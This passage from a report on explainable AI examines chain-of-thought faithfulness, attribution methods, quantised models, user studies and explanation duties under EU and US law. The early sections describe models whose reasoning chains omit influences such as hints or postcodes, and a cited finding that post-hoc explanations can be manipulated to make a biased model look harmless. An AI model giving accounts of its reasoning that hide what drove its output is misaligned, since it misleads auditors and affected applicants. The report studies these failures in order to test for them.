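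They also measured the probability of the final answer after each step of the chain. In the chat models, it usually stayed flat, which suggests the answer was settled from the start. In the distilled models, it rose, often sharply near the end.

The distilled models clearly used their chains of thought, but the study doesn't show that distillation increased this reliance, because it did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself. The distilled models were also much more uncertain before reasoning. Because they had learned to reason before answering, their immediate answers may have been little better than guesses, which were likely to change after reasoning.

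A model can rely on its chain of thought even when the chain omits something that influenced it. Suppose the postcode on a loan application makes a model more likely to write about the applicant's debts than about their steady salary, and the paragraph about debts leads it to refuse the loan. Deleting that paragraph would change the answer, so the model passes the cutting test. But the postcode appears nowhere in the chain, even though it influenced which argument the model wrote.

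Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw this pattern when they added hints. In two of the distilled models, chains that did not mention the hint often still raised the probability of the hinted answer step by step. QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, showed the reverse. The hinted answer was already likely before the chain began, and the chain mentioned the hint without changing the answer much. The distilled models would therefore do better on a cutting test, and QwQ-32B would do better on a hint test.

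### Quantised models reason for longer without benefit

Heavy quantisation can make chains of thought much longer. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, four of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the smallest model's results on 500 mathematics problems.

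| Version | Accuracy | Average length of chain (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 |

Rounding only the weights to 4 bits largely preserved both accuracy and length, and larger models coped better even at 3 bits.

Many of the extra errors came after the model had found the right answer. In 19 of the small model's 72 errors at full precision, it reached the correct answer in its chain of thought and then abandoned it. With 3-bit AWQ, this happened in 139 of 265 errors. Rounding had the largest effect where the model was already uncertain about the next token, especially on words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". It barely affected mathematical symbols.

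Lowering the scores of 50 such words during generation shortened the chains by 12% to 23% on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. But a chain with fewer expressions of doubt may look more decisive to an auditor than the model's probabilities justify. Lotfi and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so a team that uses this method should repeat its faithfulness tests with the scores lowered.

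OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are more informative, but it lengthened them by giving a model more reasoning effort. Heavily quantised models write longer chains because of rounding errors, so the finding doesn't apply to them. These models might also do better on a hint test simply because a longer chain has more room to mention the hint.

### Testing a compressed model's accounts

A lender that wants to know whether its compressed model's accounts are faithful could combine the tests as follows:

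1. **Choose an influence that matters.** Take real applications and change only the postcode. This tests a likely bias, while a professor's opinion does not.
2. **Measure chance changes.** Run each unaltered application several times, so that random variation doesn't count as an effect of the postcode.
3. **Report two rates.** Count how often the postcode changes the decision, and how often the account mentions it when it does. Compression can change either rate.
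4. **Check what people will see.** Score the chain of thought and the final explanation separately, and have a person check a sample of the automatic judgements.
5. **Test the stated reasons.** If an account blames debts, lower the debts in the application and run it again.
6. **Cut the chain** to see whether the decision depends on it.
7. **Repeat everything on the original model**, with the same prompts and the same judge, to see whether a problem began with compression.

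Most of these steps only require running the model and reading its text, so the lender can also use them on a quantised file from a third party. If the lender doesn't have the original model, it has to skip the last step, but it can still check whether the deployed model's accounts leave out the postcode.

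## Whether post-hoc explanations can give transparency

Tests can show that a particular explanation misdescribes a model. Some critics go further and argue that post-hoc explanations can't make a complicated model transparent at all.

Whether post-hoc explanations can give transparency depends on what people want from it. Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the word "interpretability" covers several aims. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change, an engineer may want to find faults, and a regulator may want assurance that there are none. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

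### From "wrong somewhere" to "wrong here"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong on some inputs.
3. Users can't know whether the input in front of them is one of these.
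4. So they can't trust the explanation, or the model it explains.
5. Where mistakes are costly, organisations should use models that people can read directly.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original. The first two steps hold for explanations of that kind but not for narrower statements. For example, "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" is incomplete, but it can be exactly true of a network with billions of weights, and running the network once confirms it.

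Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations. A saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In one example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

The third step is the weakest. Rudin argues that users can't trust explanations that agree with the model 90% of the time, because a tenth of them are incorrect. But errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose a simple model imitates a lender's network on 1,000 past applications and gives a different decision on 100 of them. If 80 of those are among the 200 borderline applications, the error rate is 40% for borderline cases and 2.5% for the rest. The lender can also run both models on any application to see whether they agree.

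This reply doesn't address the problem illustrated by the lender's two models, which is that models can make the same decisions for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. An imitation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time could therefore give the wrong reasons in every case.

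### Models that are simple by design

Rudin's last step assumes that readable models perform well enough. One piece of evidence is a complete model, produced by a rule-learning program called CORELS, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- Men aged 18 to 20: arrest
- People aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: arrest
- People with more than three prior offences: arrest
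- Everyone else: no arrest

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires also create more chances for typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides some incidental support. Its logistic regression, a readable weighted sum, matched a neural network at 84% accuracy in predicting COMPAS risk groups. On German credit data, the regression scored 74% and the network 70%, though that test covered only 200 people.

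Readable models can also lead to better data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did.

The case is weaker for images and language. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and proposes building some interpretability into the networks rather than replacing them. For language, the readable sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained need far more compute than ordinary ones, so a readable model cannot yet replace a leading language model.

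For tabular data, teams can use distillation to act on Rudin's argument. If a small decision tree imitates a network well enough to serve as its explanation, a team can consider deploying the tree instead. The tree would then make the decisions, so its disagreements with the network would no longer make the explanation wrong. The team would still have to check that the tree's decisions are good enough, but it can measure that directly.

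### An impossibility theorem

Rudin's argument shows only that a simplified explanation fails on some inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can fail on the input they are explaining.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

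The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of simple linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours within the range, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

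specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its chance of correctly recognising the second, each in the worst case among all models with that behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. The table gives four ways a lender's score could depend on income, with straight lines between the points. The applicant's income is 2 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 2 minus the score at 0.

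| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 2 | Score at 3 | Attribution | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Score rises |

An attribution of 1 is compatible with all three effects. Models A and D are identical for every income from 1 to 3, but their attributions differ because the models differ at the baseline. The proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model elsewhere to produce any desired attribution.

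People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce a model like B. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read heatmaps for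 whole regions.

### Questions that remain answerable

Attributions still correctly measure what they are defined to measure. In the table, an attribution of 1 shows that an income of 2 scores one point more than an income of 0. If the whole model is linear, attributions also show how any other change in the inputs would affect the score.

The gradient reliably predicts how a small enough change to the input will affect a model's output. But if a compressed model rounds its activations, the gradient is usually zero and irrelevant to any change an applicant could make.

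The most general solution is to run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the score can change by at most L for each unit of a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random queries within a range of width δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

They also never detect an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows very quickly when several features change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 for a 90% chance. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that rounds its activations, because its score can jump and so has no such limit L. Each query's result is still correct for the value it tests.

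An auditor who can change the postcode and rerun a lender's model doesn't need an attribution to find out whether the postcode affects the output. Attributions are more useful when the model has thousands of features and the auditor has to decide which ones to change first.

### High scores for irrelevant features

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) criticises Shapley values because they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The paper defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output.

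Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. SHAP averages over the values of missing features. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, and 1.25 when only feature 2 is known. The Shapley values are:

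feature 1: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

feature 2: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that determines the output gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features on all 16 inputs. They emphasise the share of functions with a problem on at least one input. For the more serious problems, the share of function-input pairs affected, calculated from their counts, is much lower.

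| Problem | Functions affected | Individual cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) points to the vast number of counterexamples in response to the possible objection that these are toy models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the wrong ranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same fault. These results don't show how often wrong rankings occur in trained models.

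Another objection is that a different definition of Shapley values might avoid the problem. Replacing missing features with zeros doesn't help in the two-feature example, where feature 1 then has a Shapley value of 0.5 and feature 2 has a value of 1.

A better reply is that Shapley values measure something other than relevance. They divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features. Feature 2 gets credit because it affects the output we should expect when feature 1 is unknown, and feature 1 gets zero because its two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it fails to match relevance, so part of their conclusion follows from the definition. Their criticism still applies to anyone who reads a score of zero as "this feature made no difference", because changing feature 1 alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing feature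 2 alone does nothing.

The critics have since narrowed their claim. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features rather than to Shapley values themselves. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé propose replacing that quantity with one that gives a set of features 1 if their values guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

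This is still a post-hoc explanation, so these critics don't share Rudin's conclusion. It is also less rigorous on complex models, where checking a guarantee over all inputs takes too long, so the software checks only a sample. A set of features can then pass because the sample contains no counterexample, even if one exists elsewhere.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP with those from their own method, using an overlap score where 1 is a perfect match. The average score ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset to 0 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They report essentially no correlation between the two methods, but that claim is too strong for the smallest datasets. The comparison also doesn't count how often SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

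### How people choose when methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Their experiments with six methods confirmed that disagreement is common, but how much the methods disagreed varied greatly. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

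Disagreement alone doesn't show that any method is wrong, since a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. The way people resolve disagreements is more worrying. In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition pick the explanation that seems more plausible, whether or not it is faithful.

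Krishna and colleagues also report how people resolve disagreements between explanations in their everyday work. Only 14 people answered, and 12 of them (86%) either described a personal rule of thumb or said they had no way to resolve disagreements. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes another approach and trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. This reduces the confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos point out in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI* that people can also manipulate post-hoc explanations to make a biased model look harmless.

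### The case for post-hoc explanations

An approximation can be useful if people know how large its error is. Tang and colleagues estimate one part of that error by repeating an explanation many times and measuring how much the results vary. They reduce each explanation to a single number, based on how the model's output changes as they reveal the top-ranked features. The spread of these numbers widened, as it should, when they gave LIME only a tenth of the background data. An explanation with a narrow spread is repeatable but may still be wrong every time.

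*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that demanding full transparency before trusting an AI system's output may be too strict, because science done entirely by people also involves uncertainty. This argument suits research better than lending, because other scientists can repeat an experiment, while a refused loan applicant usually sees one decision and can't run the model.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can also agree with much of the criticism and ask for better-defined tasks, as Shanklin and colleagues do for tests of faithfulness. Bilodeau and colleagues start from the criticism but similarly conclude that once a user has defined the task precisely, it is possible to look for a method that solves it. Their theorem rules out guarantees only for certain methods and questions.

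Explanations and related tests have also helped expose faults. One network for analysing X-rays was responding to the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. By editing prompts, Karvonen and colleagues found that a language model misdescribed some code because of the parameter names in the code.

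Post-hoc explanations are better suited to an engineer looking for faults than to a regulator seeking assurance that there are none, because finding a fault is easier than ruling one out. If a heatmap highlights the word "portable", an engineer can cover the word and run the model again, which would show with little effort if the heatmap was wrong. A heatmap that highlights only the lungs suggests no such experiment, and a user may take it as proof that the model is sound. Every method that Adebayo and colleagues tested did poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background.

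### What would count against each side

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but had not found one in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. A convincing counterexample would be a task where a team tried seriously to build a readable model, including by repeatedly reworking the data, and still lost accuracy that mattered. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would produce this kind of evidence. A stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well.

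Experiments can show that a theorem matters less in practice, though they cannot disprove it. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that real training might give networks a structure that makes attributions informative. Evidence from many trained networks that SHAP reliably predicts the effect of changing a feature would support that possibility. Marques-Silva and Huang's result would matter less if a count across trained models showed that SHAP rarely ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones.

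Anyone who defends post-hoc explanations on the grounds that they can be tested has to accept the results when they fail. There is no reason to use an explanation of the deployed model for its stated purpose if it does no better than a random ranking, or if a few direct queries to the model would answer the same question. A readable model that is as accurate as the deployed one would also remove most of the need for a post-hoc explanation. A lender with a table of incomes and missed payments can often build such a model and should try that first, but a hospital that needs to classify X-rays may have no readable model that is accurate enough.

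## What explanations do for users, and what the law requires of them

When no readable model is accurate enough, a doctor or loan officer may receive a post-hoc explanation along with the model's answer. In most experiments, the answer improves people's decisions far more than the explanation does.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

| Outcome | Typical measure | What a good result can hide |
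|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of how useful or satisfying the explanation is | The explanation may be false |
| Trust | Ratings of trust in the system | The system may not deserve it |
| Correct reliance | How often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones | The benefit may come from the answer, not the explanation |
| Predicting the model | How often people can guess its answer to a new input | They may still not know whether that answer is right |

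*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explanations and trust. This correlation does not show whether people trusted the right systems.

People also have clear preferences among explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study of 118 people without medical expertise, in which counterfactual examples scored higher than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The crowd workers in Weber and colleagues' pruning study and the raters in Wang and colleagues' quantisation study also gave their impressions of explanations. None of these ratings measures whether people made better decisions.

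### When the person and the model are equally good

Many early experiments that seemed to show explanations help used models far more accurate than the people being tested. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with help from a model and its explanations, while the model alone was 87.0% accurate. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy.

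*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. The 1,626 participants, about 100 per condition, judged beer or book reviews or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and confidence, and others also saw highlighted words or written reasons.

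On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the model's confidence score, and 88% when LIME highlights were added. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there without help.

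Participants' opinions did not match these results. On logic questions, 63% found the model's help useful when it came with reasons written by a person, compared with 45% when it came with only a confidence score, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Bansal and colleagues also warn that testing whether people can predict the model's answers can mislead about how well they will decide. For example, someone may know that a model always answers "pneumonia" for patients over 80 and still need medical skill to tell when that answer is wrong.

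### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Without a model's help, they were 73.0% accurate. They then saw three cases with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one, and about half of the clinicians also got heatmaps.

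| Model | Change in accuracy, no heatmaps | Change in accuracy, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, but the heatmaps clearly did not restore the accuracy lost to the model's bias.

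The fault was visible in these heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinician still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and then overrule the model.

### What the newer studies add

The best estimate of what explanations add comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. It measures the effect as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation.

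| Comparison | Participants | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explained model against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 |
| Explained model against the same kind of help without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | – | 0.05 (not significant) |

A difference of 0.09 is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of people with explanations would do better than the average person without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The studies with a high risk of bias reported the largest gain, 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual examples, which people in the 118-person study had liked best, had an effect of −0.02.

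Individual studies show the same pattern. The imaging review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, participants estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave a difficult task to only about 27 people, judging by its test statistics.

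| Task | Alone | With the model's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Difficult task, accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |

On the difficult task, people became more confident over the three stages, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. All three studies showed the explanation after the answer, when people may already have made up their minds, so the studies could understate its effect. In the ultrasound study, explanations helped some participants and hurt others, a difference that an average would not show.

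In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest that people need feedback to learn when to rely on a model. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing each human–AI team with whichever partner did better alone. Teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner (−0.31, on a scale like Haag's). Teams with both tended to do better (0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

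This idea is promising, but none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so they can't establish cause. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but they did just as well when the AI showed only a confidence score.

### Why a plausible explanation can do worse than none

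Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, users accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so they are right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of questions. If persuasive explanations raise acceptance to 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, their accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%.

In general, an explanation improves yes-or-no decisions only if

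p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) > (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

where p is the model's accuracy. The damage is therefore greatest where the model is weakest. For a group of patients on whom it is right half the time, the same explanations would lower users' accuracy from 70% to 57.5%.

A faithful explanation can contain a clue that the answer is wrong, such as a highlighted hospital stamp, while a plausible but unfaithful one replaces that clue with a sensible-sounding reason. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an experiment with 136 people, incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on the model and how well they performed with it.

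Bansal and colleagues' experiment with logic questions comes close to a direct test. The researchers had no automatic method for explaining the model's answers, so one of them wrote a convincing argument for each option, including the wrong ones. These arguments had no connection to the model's computation. When the model was wrong, people who read the argument for its answer did worse than those who saw only its confidence.

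### Where explanations have helped

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance. The task suits explanations because a reader can check a highlighted phrase in a report, which few people can do with a highlighted patch on a scan.

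*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect advice. Explanations made the clinicians better overall at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* provides weaker evidence because it tested only correct advice, so it can't distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree.

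### The duty to explain in EU law

A person affected by a decision may have a legal right to an explanation even if the explanation would not improve anyone's decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Scholars long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

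A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula or a list of every computing step is not enough.

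The Court suggested that a company could say to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to significant decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

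It is unclear when people can start using this right. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the timetable that July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the new date for the duties on Annex III systems.

The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, so a company could argue that Article 86 covers no system until 2 December 2027. A refused applicant could reply that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86. Organisations are safer treating the right as in force until a court settles the point.

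### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit in the US

US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official interpretation requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

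The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, issued a circular in 2022 confirming that they apply fully to complex algorithms, and another on such notices in 2023. It withdrew both in 2025, along with other guidance. In April 2026, a final rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results alone. Neither the withdrawal nor the new rule changed the duty to give accurate reasons.

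| Duty | Faithfulness | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes: what was "actually applied" | Yes: concise and intelligible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Implied, with no stated test of accuracy | Yes: "clear and meaningful" |
| US Regulation B | Yes: factors "actually considered or scored" | In part: specific reasons, but not how they counted |

### How a bank would pick the reasons

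Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure that they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo:

1. Choose a reference, the profile of an applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Group related inputs into factors, for example three measures of late payment into one.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the rise in the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), from the reference to the refused applicant.
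4. Name the factors with the largest values.

They tried it on a neural network trained on simulated credit card data. The network refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference.

| Factor | Contribution | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
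| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Share of credit limits in use | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Late payments | 0 | 0% |

The notice would name credit history and inquiries. But the contributions add up to the gap of 3.24 between the applicant and a very safe customer, while the applicant missed approval by only 0.22. The procedure therefore mostly explains the difference between an acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

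Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused applicants rather than approving them, and should help them see where they fell short. One official example compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its illustration doesn't use one. The case is strong but not conclusive, because another official example uses the average of all applicants.

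The case for ranking reasons by Shapley value is weaker in this setting. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of credit limits raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
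| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Correcting the figure for credit use would help the applicant most, but if that figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking by the last column does not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open.

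When inputs are grouped, the lender still has to find the specific reason within the group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a high value for a group such as revolving credit does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. It also notes that contributions that add up exactly to the gap do not show that the lender chose a suitable reference.

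### If the reasons come from the original model

Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss compressed models, so this is an inference from the wording of the rules. If a compressed model made the decision, the factors "actually scored" are the ones that model scored. Reasons computed on the original model meet the requirement only if they are also true of the compressed model.

The hypothetical lender's two models show how this can fail. An applicant has an income of 0.2, one year in the job and no missed payments. Both models refuse the application, with scores of 0.44 and 0.18 against a threshold of 0.5. The reference has an income of 0.6, five years in the job and no missed payments, and the compressed model barely approves it.

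| Factor | Shortfall, original model | Shortfall, compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Years in job | 1.20 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 |

The original model's main reason is too little time in the job, which the deployed model does not use. If the applicant stayed for four more years on the same income, the original model would give a score of 1.64, but the deployed model would still give 0.18 and refuse.

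The same reasoning applies in the EU. Telling this applicant that five years in the job would have led to approval would misdescribe the procedure "actually applied", even though the Court of Justice suggested this kind of statement. Article 86 likewise concerns the system whose output the lender used.

With five factors, the bank's procedure takes only 2⁵ = 32 runs of the deployed model, so the lender has little practical excuse for using the original model here. The lender should also confirm that the deployed model approves the reference.
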